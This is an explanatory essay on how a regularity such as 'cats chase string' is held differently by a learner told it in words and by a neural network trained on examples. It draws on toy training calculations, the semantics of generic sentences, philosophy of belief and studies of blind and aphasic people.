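# How a rule learned as statistics differs from a rule stated in words, and when both lead to the same actions

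## The question and the basic terms

People and machines can learn a general fact about the world in at least two ways. Someone can state it to them, or they can meet enough instances that their behaviour comes to fit it. For example, a person can be told that cats chase string, or can learn it by living with cats, without ever hearing or forming the sentence. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, learn in something like the second way. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the network's outputs fit its data, and no step writes down a rule. The question is what each kind of learner has learned, how the two differ, and why both can still lead to the same actions.

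### Three learners

Suppose two children and a neural network connected to a robot arm each try to get a cat out from under a sofa by dangling a string at the edge. The first child has never seen a cat chase string, but a parent once told her that cats do. The second learned it by watching cats on many afternoons, without anyone mentioning it. The network was trained to predict video.

The two children and the network have more in common than the movement. Each has something that links string to what cats do, and that link affects the action. If the parent had said that cats chase torchlight, the first child would have looked for a torch. The second child and the network would have done the same if the cats the child saw and the cats in the network's video had ignored string and chased torchlight.

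The differences show up when we ask for anything else. The first child can repeat the sentence to a friend, but she can't learn from it how fast to pull the string. The second child probably has a good idea of how fast to pull it and how quickly a cat loses interest in a string that lies still, but she might not be able to state the general rule. If the network's video came without speech or captions, its data contained no sentences.

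Real children do not fit these two cases exactly. The first must already know something about cats and chasing to understand the sentence, and the second has a language in which she could state the rule if she thought about it. The network needs some way to turn its predictions about cats into arm movements that move the string, and describing this requires a few technical terms.

### Parameters, activations and one step of training

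A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight or a parameter. When an input arrives, every unit computes a number called its activation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, a unit multiplies the activation of each sending unit by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, and usually puts the sum through another simple function, such as one that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The results pass to the next layer of units, and so on to the output.

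Training sets a network's weights. For example, a network too small to be useful might have two inputs and one output. The first input is 1 when a moving string is in view and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 when a cat is in view and 0 otherwise. The output is a forecast of whether the cat will lunge in the next second, where 1 means a lunge and 0 means none. The string weight starts at 0.2 and the cat weight at 0.1.

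1. Predict. A clip shows a cat and a moving string, so the output is 1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3.
2. Compare. The cat lunges. The right answer was 1, and the error is 0.7.
3. Adjust. Each weight changes by the error times its own input times a small step size, here 0.1. Both weights rise by 0.07, to 0.27 and 0.17. The same clip would now produce 0.44, which is nearer the mark.

Suppose the next clip shows a cat with no string, and the cat stays put. The forecast is 0.17 and the right answer is 0, so the cat weight drops to 0.153. The string weight doesn't change, because its input was 0. If the cats in the clips always lunge at string and never otherwise, many repetitions will push the string weight towards 1 and the cat weight towards 0. The network's output will then fit the rule about cats and string, although training has changed only two numbers.

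Large networks start from raw inputs such as the brightness of pixels, rather than an input already marked "string" as in this toy. The units in between must learn to respond to useful patterns as part of the same training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of an image model might learn to detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. With many layers, the adjustment step also needs a method for working out which way to nudge each weight. The usual method is backpropagation, which traces the error back from the output through the layers.

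A network that learns from video also needs nobody to supply the right answers, since the video contains them. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at Meta. The researchers took more than a million hours of internet video, hid patches of each clip, and trained a network of up to a billion parameters to predict the missing content. The network turned the hidden patches into lists of numbers that summarised them, and the error was the distance between the predicted and actual summaries rather than between pixels. The aim was for the network to learn predictable things, such as the path of a moving object, and leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of each blade of grass.

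After training, the parameters stay fixed while people use the network. Activations last only while the network processes a particular input. So a trained network that keeps the fact about cats from one clip to the next must store it in the parameters, and that fact can affect the forecast for a given clip only through the activations.

### In the parameters or in the context

A network can take in new information while its parameters stay fixed. A language model, which is a network trained to predict text, can read "cats chase string" in a user's message and use it in the reply. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) distinguishes two places where a trained model can hold new data. Data that it reads as context are held in a state that the unchanged model computes afresh each time it runs. Further training, called fine-tuning, writes the data into the parameters instead.

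The two places differ in how long they keep information. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that learning in context does not change the parameters, so whatever the model picked up is gone by the next call unless someone puts it into the input again. A user who wants the model to consider the fact about cats tomorrow has to include it again then.

This contrast differs from the one between the two children, because how a fact arrived is separate from where it is now stored. A language model's training text may contain "cats chase string" hundreds of times, in which case a sentence has affected the parameters. A video network may have a few seconds of one particular cat in its present input, in which case the context holds raw observation and no words. The child who heard the sentence from her parent still remembers it a week later, so hearing a fact is not much like holding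 it in context, except perhaps for the first minute. Experiments on language models often vary either how a fact arrived or where it is stored while holding the other fixed.

### Representations, policies and world models

A representation is an internal state that stands for something in the world and is used that way by the rest of the system. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that machine-learning researchers sometimes call any pattern of activations a representation, even if it has no clear function of encoding anything. They prefer the narrower sense, in which a representation has the function of carrying information about external things and thereby driving suitable behaviour. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, observe that if carrying information were enough for representation, a person's heart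 rate would represent that person's excitement.

Williams and colleagues also separate the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational item, such as a pattern of activity across some units. The content is what that pattern stands for, such as a cat. Researchers can ask which contents a network represents without asking which units represent them, and vice versa.

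Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a policy as a mapping from everything the agent has observed and done so far, together with its task, to a probability for each possible action. If a robot has just seen a cat disappear under a sofa and its task is to get the cat out, a good policy gives a high probability to lowering a string. The definition doesn't specify how the mapping works inside. A policy might apply a rule, run through possible futures, or reproduce what people did in recordings of similar situations.

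A world model predicts what will happen next, given the present state and an action. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism carrying a "small-scale model" of reality could try out alternatives and choose the best. The term is not always used this way. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) leave actions for later work and ask only whether a network computes a simplified state of the world and uses it to produce its output. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that works out its position on a floor plan from its camera images, then uses that position to set its motor commands.

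The part about actions is essential for the cat under the sofa. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists it among the properties that distinguish a world model from a mere predictor. A world model must predict what would happen if the agent did one thing rather than another. Zhu explains that a network trained only on video can't do this, because it predicts the next frames from the earlier ones and so averages over whatever the people in the recordings tended to do. Suppose that in one clip out of ten somebody fetches a string for a cat under a sofa. Given the opening frames, the network will predict that the cat most likely stays where it is. It will make a different prediction if a string already dangles there, but nothing in the network connects the string's arrival with any command to a robot arm.

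So the third learner needs a second round of training. Assran and colleagues froze their video network and trained another predictor on top of it, with about 300 million parameters, using less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and a record of the arm's movements. This predictor takes a proposed movement as part of its input, so a planning program can use it to predict the results of candidate movements. The program compares each prediction with an image of the goal, carries out the first step of the best candidate, and repeats the process from a new observation. The whole system is a policy that contains a world model. Its goal has to come from outside, because training on video doesn't supply one.

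### Content, format and use

When people ask whether a network "knows" that cats chase string, they often combine three separate questions. The first is about content, or what the learner represents about cats and string. The second is about format, or the form in which the learner holds that content. The third is about use, or what the learner can do with the representation and what it actually does.

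*The Formats of Cognitive Representation* (Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, 2023) introduces format, the least familiar of these terms, by asking whether a representation is a map, a photo or a sentence. Representations in different formats can often have the same content, but some formats suit a given purpose better than others. A photograph of a politician is more useful than a verbal description for finding her in a crowd, while the description is better for drawing attention to a small feature of her face. Knowledge about cats and string could likewise take the form of a sentence, a table of probabilities, or weights spread through a network.

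Their more telling example, from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, is about baboons. Female baboons in some species live in a ranked society, with families above and below one another and ranks within each family, and they cope well when the order changes. Camp hypothesizes that they represent it in something like a family tree. When an individual moves in a tree, her relations to all the others change at once, whereas a baboon with a list of sentences ("X outranks Y", "X outranks Z") would have to revise them one by one. The two formats could therefore hold the same facts but differ a good deal in how much work it takes to update them.

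Baker and colleagues distinguish four things we might mean when we say that an internal state represents something. First, the state may carry information. Second, the information may be useful, which depends on the task. The texture of a maze's walls matters to a rat trying to climb out, but not to one running to the food. Third, the information may be in a usable format. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to determine whether the object in view is a cat, but they need much more processing before the rest of the brain can act on it. Fourth, the system may actually use the state, meaning that the state affects what happens downstream. A state can meet the first three conditions without meeting the fourth. For example, a network might contain a clear and easily readable signal about string that has no effect on its choice of action.

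Much confused argument about neural networks comes from mixing up these questions. The fact that a network contains only numbers doesn't show that it cannot represent anything about cats, since a digital photograph is only numbers too. That argument wrongly infers content from format. Others wrongly infer format from use when they see the robot arm lower the string and conclude that the rule must be written down somewhere inside. The second child dangles the string without ever having framed the rule. Philosophers use the term "tacit knowledge" when they discuss what would justify saying that a system has a rule it does not state, but the behaviour with the string is not enough by itself to answer that question.

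The sections below cover content, then format, then use. Content comes first because "cats chase string" has no word for how many cats or how often, and it is not obvious what a person commits to by accepting the sentence.

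## What the sentence says and what a person keeps after hearing it

Linguists call a general statement with no word for quantity, such as "cats chase string" or "dogs bark", a generic sentence. One cat that ignores string disproves "all cats chase string" but not "cats chase string". The generic sentence also means more than "some cats chase string". Tessler and Goodman (2016) point out in *The Language of Generalization* that some kangaroos may well have spots, yet "kangaroos have spots" would be an odd thing to assert.

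"Cats chase string" doesn't specify what share of cats have the habit or how often a cat with the habit acts on it. Tessler and Goodman treat sentences such as "John runs" as generalisations over occasions, and how often someone must do the activity for the sentence to be true depends on the activity. A few climbs a year are enough for "Mary climbs mountains", but three runs in a year are not enough for "John runs". "Cats chase string" generalises over both cats and occasions. It also omits the conditions that the string has to move and the cat has to be awake and looking. A hearer must supply these details from what she knows about animals, or learn them by trying string with cats.

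### When people accept a generic sentence

A generic's truth doesn't depend only on whether most members of the kind have the property. About half of all robins lay eggs and about half are female, but people accept "robins lay eggs" and balk at "robins are female". They also accept "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus", although few mosquitoes do. And if all nine justices of the US Supreme Court happened to have even social security numbers, "Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers" would still sound false.

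The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie argues that generics express a default way of generalising, more basic than words like "most". In Tessler and Goodman's summary of her account, whether a generic is true depends partly on the kind of exceptions it has. A male robin is a "negative" exception to "robins lay eggs" because he doesn't lay any, but a "positive" exception to "robins are female" because he has a rival property, being male. A generic is true if some members have the property, all the exceptions are negative, and the property is either characteristic of the kind (as a way of moving is for an animal) or striking (dangerous, for example). A property that is neither must belong to nearly all members, as in "barns are red".

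On Leslie's account, a few infected mosquitoes are enough to make the sentence about mosquitoes true, because West Nile virus can kill people, which makes carrying it striking, and an uninfected mosquito merely lacks it. The sentence about cats is less clear. If chasing string counts as characteristic of cats, perhaps as part of how they hunt and play, the sentence would be true even if only a minority did it. Otherwise nearly all cats would have to do it. A child who has never met a cat can't tell from the sentence which of these applies.

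Tessler and Goodman redefine prevalence as the probability that the next member of the kind will have the property. This handles the Supreme Court example, since nobody thinks that an even number helps a lawyer get appointed, so the next justice has about a one in two chance of having one. A generic is true when the prevalence exceeds some threshold, but the sentence doesn't fix the threshold, much as "tall" doesn't fix a height. The listener assumes that all thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally likely and combines this assumption with what she already believes about the property in other kinds.

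The mathematics is simple. Let P(p) be the listener's belief, before she hears anything, that the prevalence is p, and let m be the average prevalence she expects. A prevalence of p exceeds a fraction p of the equally likely thresholds. Hearing the generic therefore multiplies her belief in each value by p, and dividing by m makes the results add up to 1 again:

new belief in p = p × P(p) / m

Suppose a child who knows nothing about cats gives an 80% chance that only 1 in 100 of them chase string, a 10% chance that half do, and a 10% chance that 9 in 10 do. The share of cats she expects to chase string is about 15%. After she hears "cats chase string", the three chances become roughly 5%, 34% and 61%, and the expected share rises to about 72%. She keeps this new estimate even though the sentence contained no number, and a child with other beliefs about animals would have reached a different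 estimate.

On this account, a person judges whether a generic is true by asking whether saying it would bring a listener closer to the real prevalence than saying nothing. Under the equation above, the odds of acceptance are p/m raised to a power λ, which measures how reliably people choose the more informative option. For "robins are female", p and m are both about a half, so the odds are even. For "robins lay eggs", p is still about a half, but m is much lower because many kinds of animal never lay eggs, so the odds favor acceptance. If 1 mosquito in 100 carried West Nile virus, against an average of 1 in 1,000 across kinds of animal, p/m would be 10. With λ at about 2.5, Tessler and Goodman's estimate, the odds of acceptance would be about 300 to 1.

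Their own experiment used malaria instead. They showed 100 people thirty generic sentences about animals and asked whether they agreed with each. Another 57 people estimated what percentage of various animals had each property. More than 90% agreed that mosquitoes carry malaria. Prevalence alone explained 51% of the variation in agreement, and almost none of it among sentences with a middling prevalence. A version of the model with one fixed threshold explained 93%, but it could only sort the sentences into true, false and neither, while people's answers were more graded. For example, 69% agreed that tigers eat people and 99% that peacocks have beautiful feathers. The full model explained 99.8%, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers fitted the prevalences and the answers together and did not predict new answers. They checked that the joint fit had not distorted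 the prevalences.

Both accounts get the mosquitoes right, Leslie's because the property is dangerous and Tessler and Goodman's because it is rarer in other animals. They make different predictions about a property that is rare but harmless. Suppose 1 beetle in 100 of some species had a blue spot found on no other animal. Tessler and Goodman's formula gives high odds that people will accept "these beetles have blue spots", whereas Leslie's conditions rule the sentence out unless the spot is somehow characteristic. In an experiment by Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman on invented animals called lorches, people accepted "lorches have dangerous feathers" more readily than "lorches have purple feathers" when only 30% had the feathers. This seems to support Leslie's account. Tessler and Goodman reply that people may expect dangerous features to be rare in other animals, which lowers m, or may overestimate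 how many lorches have them. The two researchers have some pilot data for the first explanation but did not try to distinguish it from the second.

A person can also accept a generic without deciding why the kind has the property. Tessler and Goodman cite work by Prasada and colleagues in which people agreed that being striped is one aspect of being a tiger, but not that carrying malaria is one aspect of being a mosquito. A child who hears that cats chase string might or might not think that chasing string is one aspect of being a cat. If she does, she will probably expect it of kittens and lions too.

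### Sentences, pictures and distributed patterns

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town*, list six properties of language-like formats, which sentences can illustrate. A sentence consists of separate words that a speaker can use again elsewhere. The roles in a sentence are independent of the words that fill them. "Cats chase mice" and "mice chase cats" contain the same words with the same meanings, and only the order fixes who chases whom. A sentence also applies a predicate to a subject, which makes it true or false, and it can contain logical words such as "not", "or" and "all". The last two properties are that such representations are easy to use in inference and can be abstract. The word "cat", for example, covers any cat and specifies no colour or size.

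Unlike a sentence, a photograph of a cat leaping at a string has to show a particular cat in a particular posture, and usually its colour. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues use the example of a pink square. Deleting the word "square" from a description leaves "pink", but in a picture the same part represents both the colour and the shape. A photograph also has no part that means "not" or "most". A picture of a cat ignoring a string shows one cat on one occasion, and it would need a caption to mean that cats don't chase string.

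The philosopher John Haugeland divided representations into three kinds: logical ones such as sentences, iconic ones such as pictures, and distributed ones such as those in neural networks. According to Roth's *Haugeland on Representational Genera*, Haugeland rejected the common assumption that a sentence and a picture can have the same content in different forms. "The Earth is round" picks out an object and attributes a property to it. A silhouette of the Earth against a bright background gives only a pattern of light and dark from one point of view. If the Earth were transparent, the sentence would still be true but the silhouette would be inaccurate. Getting from the silhouette to the sentence takes knowledge of the world, such as which objects normally produce which patterns.

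This conflicts with Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's view that representations in different formats can often share their content. Some of the disagreement is about the word "content". In a footnote that Roth quotes, Haugeland says he uses it to mean the thing represented, as the representation presents it. A photograph and a sentence can be about the same cat, even if they present it differently. Haugeland's point still matters for the network that learned from video, because no frame contains the generalisation that cats chase string. Anything in the network that corresponds to that generalisation must come from how training combined many clips.

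Browning explains in *Making Common Sense* that Haugeland suggested thinking of distributed representations as skills. A table tennis player's skill links the look of a spinning ball and the swing that produced it to an effective return. In a network that drives on a highway, the content is a set of links between visual patterns and responses such as braking. Nothing in it looks like a car or describes the road. The child who grew up with cats may have something similar, with the cat's crouch and the speed of the string linked to the next tug. Browning also notes that a driving network that has had little or no exposure to deer probably has no distinct representation of one, and will treat it as some other obstacle. Sentences have an advantage here because a driver can learn from one that deer cross at dusk before she has seen it happen.

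The three kinds are less separate than this may suggest. Haugeland thought that machines lacked the background familiarity needed to turn pictures into words and words into pictures. Browning points out that two early OpenAI networks did much of this after training on captioned images. CLIP matched descriptions to images, and DALL-E drew images from descriptions. A representation can also be spread over many units and still have a sentence-like structure. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that a neural network might implement a language-like format.

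### Does the hearer store a sentence?

People don't reliably keep the words they hear. Tessler and Goodman cite a study by Leslie and Gelman in which adults learned new facts such as "most spiders shed their skin". They later tended to recall these facts as generics ("spiders shed their skin"), but those who had heard generics did not tend to add "most". Their memories were therefore close to the sentences they had heard, and philosophers disagree about whether such memories are themselves sentences in some inner code.

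Jerry Fodor thought that what a person keeps is also a sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), his language of thought hypothesis holds that people think in an innate inner language shared by the whole species. On this view, to believe that cats chase string is to have a sentence with that meaning stored in the inner language, ready for use in reasoning and in deciding how to reach a goal. The inner language isn't English, so a child would have to translate what her parent tells her. One of Fodor's arguments was that anyone who can think that dogs chase cats can normally also think that cats chase dogs.

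Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think the best evidence now comes from finding language-like properties together in minds without language. In one task, an experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups and then shows that one cup is empty. Many animals and two-year-old children choose the other cup, as if they had reasoned "A or B, not A, therefore B". But they could also succeed by thinking "maybe A" and "maybe B" and dropping the first thought when they see that cup A is empty. To separate these explanations, Mody and Carey used two pairs of cups and hid a reward in each pair. When one cup is shown to be empty, its partner must contain a reward, while each cup in the other pair only might. Children of two and a half fail this version, but three-year-olds and five-year-olds pass. An African grey parrot named Griffin chose correctly on nearly every trial of a modified version in which guessing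 would succeed a third of the time.

The main objection is that other formats could also produce such behaviour. Leahy and Carey suggest that a child or animal could simulate one possibility after another without any symbol for "or". Quilty-Dunn and colleagues answer with experiments such as one by Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues on twelve-month-olds. During the inference, the infants' pupils widened and their eyes moved to the hidden object, as adults' did. This makes it likely that infants and adults share a process, but both might be using simulation in this task. Even if infants and parrots have inner symbols for "not" and "or", the belief about cats and string could be in another format, because Quilty-Dunn and colleagues allow for several formats in one mind.

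Other philosophers, including David Lewis and Elisabeth Camp, have proposed that beliefs are, or can be, more like maps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the best argument for this is that people seem to adjust many beliefs at once without effort. For example, a child who learns that the animal next door is a cat, not a small dog, will expect it to climb, purr and chase string. A map makes this easy because moving one item changes its relations to all the others, as in the baboons' family tree.

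The theory that beliefs are like maps has difficulty with contradictions and vagueness. People hold inconsistent beliefs, but a single map can't show one mountain in two places, so the theory needs several maps and some way of relating them. "There are some lakes east of the mountain" is hard to map because it leaves open how many lakes there are and where. "Cats chase string" is at least as hard, since it leaves open how many cats, how often and under what conditions. The theory that beliefs are like inner sentences can account for it more easily.

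Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, argues that what someone believes does not depend on the inner format. In his view, to believe that there is beer in the fridge is to be disposed to go there for a beer, say "yes" when asked, feel surprised if the fridge is empty, and infer that there is beer in the house, whether or not a stored representation underlies these dispositions. His best argument is that believing comes in degrees. Over the years he went from recalling the surname of his college roommate's best friend to merely recognising it, and finally forgot it, with no moment at which the belief disappeared. Someone can easily have some of the dispositions and not others, but it is hard to say what half-storing a sentence would be.

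This view fits the learners in the running example reasonably well. The child who grew up with cats has most of the dispositions of someone who believes that cats chase string, and would probably agree that they do if asked. The child who heard the sentence will repeat it and fetch a string, but may be less surprised by a cat that ignores the string. The network with the robot arm uses string but has no disposition to agree to anything, so it has only some of these dispositions.

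The main objection, from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, is that a list of dispositions is superficial because it only describes the pattern that needs explaining. In their view, a stored representation explains why the child both says "cats chase string" and reaches for the string, because speech and action draw on the same item. Schwitzgebel replies that nobody explains an extravert's behaviour by positing an inner switch set to "E". Something inside the person causes the behaviour, but it need not be a single item that matches the word. He seems right that their explanation is only as good as the evidence for the stored item. But his reply also means that we can't learn what the hearer stored from his account of belief and need experiments to find out.

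The storage view also has the strange consequence that hearing a sentence can be enough to make someone believe it. According to Schwitzgebel, Mandelbaum accepts that someone who hears "dogs are made of paper" believes it even after rejecting it as absurd, because she stores the representation and it begins to affect her thinking. She also believes that dogs are not made of paper. Schwitzgebel would say that she has two conflicting representations, if the evidence supports them, and that neither is a belief merely because it is stored.

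### Evidence from blindness, brain imaging and aphasia

Studies of people born blind can test what someone can learn about appearances without seeing them. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave a set of tasks to 20 people born blind and to two groups of sighted people, of 20 and 35. The blind participants knew a good deal about how animals look, but differed from the sighted on some details. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* reports that blind and sighted participants judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows.

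Blind people may work out much of what they know about how animals look for themselves. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Blind people can't see color but understand it the same way*, they make informed guesses from an understanding of why animals look as they do, for instance that land mammals have legs. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argue in *Sighted people's language is not helpful* that the way sighted people talk does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. If so, an animal's colour is harder to learn from what others say than the fact that it has legs, which a person can infer from knowing it is a land mammal.

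Colour is a purer case than size or shape because people cannot perceive it by touch. People born blind understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why, in research by Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University described by the National Eye Institute (2021). This contradicts the idea, usually attributed to the philosopher John Locke, that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow only as an arbitrary fact. The researchers also described unfamiliar objects, such as a spiky green gem the size of a hand or a triangular yellow gadget, and asked how likely another one was to have the same colour. Blind and sighted people gave the same judgements, according to The Brighter Side of News. Nobody could have answered by repeating a remembered sentence about the object, so the blind participants must have had more general beliefs about why things have the colours they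 do.

A person can know a fact without using it spontaneously. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, though a few did not. When asked to sort the fruits and vegetables into groups, the blind participants did not use colour. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found a similar pattern when blind and sighted people mimed words and listed the features of things. The two groups shared much of their knowledge but differed in fine detail, most of all for animals, for which blind people listed fewer perceptual features. The child who has only heard about cats is probably in a similar position.

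Brain imaging suggests that the source of knowledge affects how the brain stores it. Yanchao Bi and colleagues compared how the brains of blind and sighted people store knowledge of the colours of familiar objects. A region towards the front of the left temporal lobe supported this knowledge in both groups, while some other regions supported it only in the sighted. Bi calls this dual coding. On this account, the brain has one code from the senses and another from language and thought, and a sighted person has both for the colour of a rose. This fits the two children quite well, although a brain region that is active for knowledge from language need not contain sentences.

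Work by Striem-Amit and colleagues complicates the division into two. As *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* summarises it, blind adults' brains respond differently to "rainbow" (which they can't perceive), "freedom" (which nobody can perceive) and "rain" (which they can feel and hear). So blind people don't seem to treat a visible thing as just another abstract idea. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* also found that people born blind have brain areas specialised for living things, even though they judge how similar two birds are differently from sighted people. Much of the brain's organisation of knowledge therefore develops without vision, while finer comparisons seem to depend on a person's experience.

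Aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, allows a more direct test of whether people reason in their natural language. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three people with severe aphasia who had great difficulty with grammar. In a sentence such as "the boy chased the dog", they could not reliably tell from word order who had chased whom. Yet they could do subtraction, where the order of the numbers matters, and sums with brackets. Varley and Michael Siegal had earlier described a man with severe aphasia who passed tests of causal reasoning and of working out what other people believe.

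All of these people had learned language normally before their injury, so their cases don't show that anyone could acquire such abilities without language. They do count against the view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Gilbert Harman and Peter Carruthers among others, that the structure of belief is closely tied to the thinker's own natural language. They are compatible with Fodor's hypothesis, because his inner language was never English, and with the idea of an inner map. An adult who lost her grammar might well still fetch a string for the cat, but that would not tell us whether she was using an inner language or an inner map.

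## How a network stores the regularity in its parameters

The toy network in the first section met cats that always lunged at a moving string and never lunged otherwise. Real cats are less reliable. In a slightly more realistic invented example, each clip shows a cat or a dog with a string that is either moving or still, and the network forecasts whether the animal will chase it. The true chances of a chase are:

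| | String moving | String still |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Dog | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Anyone who knew this table would probably agree that cats chase string. The network receives one clip at a time, never the table, and each clip ends in either a chase or no chase.

### How training finds the probabilities

Networks that predict which of several outcomes will occur usually learn by minimising cross-entropy. If the network gave probability q to the outcome that occurred, the loss is −log₂ q bits. If it gave a probability of 0.8 to the cat chasing the string, the loss is 0.32 bits if the cat chases it and 2.32 bits if it doesn't.

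Take 100 clips of a cat with a moving string, of which 80 end in a chase. If the network always forecasts q, its average cost is

cost = −0.8 log₂ q − 0.2 log₂ (1 − q)

This comes to 1.00 bit for a forecast of 0.5, 0.72 for 0.8, 0.92 for 0.95 and 1.34 for 0.99. A network that gives a chase a probability of 0.99 therefore does worse than one that gives it 0.5 on every clip. The minimum is at exactly 0.8. For any true chance p and forecast q, the slope of the expected loss is proportional to (1 − p)/(1 − q) − p/q, which is zero only when q equals p.

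Training reaches these weights by correcting errors, without anything in the network counting clips. For a unit that turns its total input into a probability, the cross-entropy rule is the same as the one in the first section, changing each weight by the error times the input times a small step size. When the forecast is 0.7, the 80 chases push it up by 0.3 each and the 20 failures push it down by 0.7 each. The upward pushes total 24 and the downward pushes total 14, so the forecast rises. At 0.8, the pushes total 16 in each direction, and the forecast stops drifting.

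Language models learn in the same way, with thousands of possible next words in place of two outcomes. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?* gives the example of a medical report on a confused, trembling patient whose ammonia levels "were found to be" something. Suppose a model gives "elevated" 70% and "normal" 20%, and the next word is "normal". The loss is 2.32 bits, and training slightly strengthens whatever in the model favoured "normal". The right word depends on the patient's blood, so a model can lower its average loss by learning which symptoms go with which results. This explains what training rewards, but not how well a particular model learns. A single "normal" result doesn't show that the 70% forecast was wrong, because the forecast should settle at the frequency of "elevated" across many similar reports.

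### Four numbers and their sum

The simplest network that can fit the table exactly is a single logistic unit. It has three inputs. "Moving" is 1 if the string moves, "cat" is 1 if the animal is a cat, and "both" is 1 only if a cat and a moving string appear together. The unit adds a constant called the bias to its weighted inputs and turns the total z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). Training on enough clips gives a bias of −3.89 and weights of +0.95 for "moving", +1.69 for "cat" and +2.64 for "both". The forecasts are then:

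- dog, still string: −3.89, which gives 0.02
- dog, moving string: −3.89 + 0.95 = −2.94, which gives 0.05
- cat, still string: −3.89 + 1.69 = −2.20, which gives 0.10
- cat, moving string: −3.89 + 0.95 + 1.69 + 2.64 = 1.39, which gives 0.80

The regularity that cats chase string is stored in the sums of the weights, and what each weight contributes depends on the others. If we remove the "both" input, whose weight was 2.64, and train the unit again, it settles on a bias of −5.93 and weights of +3.30 and +3.91. Its forecasts for a cat are now 0.78 with a moving string and 0.12 with a still one, and for a dog 0.07 and 0.003. These forecasts are only slightly worse than before, even though all the remaining numbers have changed a great deal.

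### What compression means

Cross-entropy also measures message length. If two people share the same forecasts, one can send the other a record of what happened using, on average, about as many bits as the cross-entropy. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) use this connection to define memorisation in *How much do language models memorize?*. A model has memorised something to the extent that having the model lets us write that thing down in fewer bits.

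If the four kinds of clip are equally common, about 24% of all clips end in a chase. Someone who knows only this overall rate needs 0.80 bits per clip to record the outcomes, while someone with the unit's four numbers needs 0.40. For a thousand clips, the record shrinks from about 800 bits to about 400. Storing the four numbers at 16 bits each takes 64 bits, compared with 16 for the overall rate, and the shorter record makes up for the extra 48 bits after about 120 clips.

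*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) uses a similar calculation with a different baseline. It adds up log₂ V + log₂ p over all the examples, where V is the number of possible answers and p is the probability the network gave to the right one. The total is the number of bits saved compared with guessing uniformly, which takes 1 bit per clip in the cat example. By this measure the unit saves 0.60 bits per clip, but 0.20 of that comes only from the fact that chases are uncommon.

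The remaining 0.40 bits are the part of each outcome that the inputs can't predict, such as a particular cat's mood. A larger network could reduce its loss on the training clips by memorising them, but that wouldn't improve its predictions on new clips.

### Hidden layers and the order of learning

Someone had to give the logistic unit its inputs "cat" and "both". A network with hidden layers, which sit between the input and the output, has to form such quantities itself. In an early demonstration in 1986, Geoffrey Hinton trained a small network on two family trees with the same shape, one English and one Italian. The network was given a person and a relation, such as "father", and had to produce the right relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked anyone as old or Italian. Yet a layer of only six hidden units came to encode each person's nationality,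 generation and branch of the family. The network also answered most of the few questions that Hinton had left out of training. The hidden units made these answers possible because what the network learned about one family could help with the other.

Hinton's simulation didn't explain when or why such features appear. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, found a case simple enough to solve exactly. Their network has an input unit for each item, a hidden layer, and an output unit for each property. It is linear, meaning that its units output the weighted sum of their inputs. It learns by minimising squared error instead of cross-entropy, but both are lowest when the forecast equals the average outcome.

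A cat, a dog, an oak and a rose can illustrate the theory. Their own small example has a canary and a salmon instead of the cat and the dog. All four items grow, the two animals move, and the two plants have leaves. Each item also has one property of its own: the cat chases string, the dog fetches sticks, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

The theory uses a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to split this table of items and properties into "modes". Each mode links a contrast between items to a contrast between properties, and has a strength s. Here the mode for what all four items share has a strength of about 2.65. The one that separates animals from plants has 1.73, and those that separate cat from dog and oak from rose have 1 each. If every mode starts at a small strength ε, the time the network takes to learn it is proportional to

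ln(s/ε) / s

With ε at 0.001, the network learns the shared properties in 3.0 units of time, to distinguish animals from plants in 4.3, and to distinguish cats from dogs in 6.9. So it learns broad distinctions before fine ones.

This happens because a mode passes through two layers of weights, and each layer learns at a rate proportional to the other's weight. When both weights are tiny, they learn slowly. As one grows, it speeds up the other, and a stronger pattern in the data makes this growth faster from the start. In a network with no hidden layer, each weight closes the remaining gap directly, and the time is proportional to ln(s/ε) without the division by s. The three times would be 7.9, 7.5 and 6.9, so the network would learn all three modes at roughly the same time.

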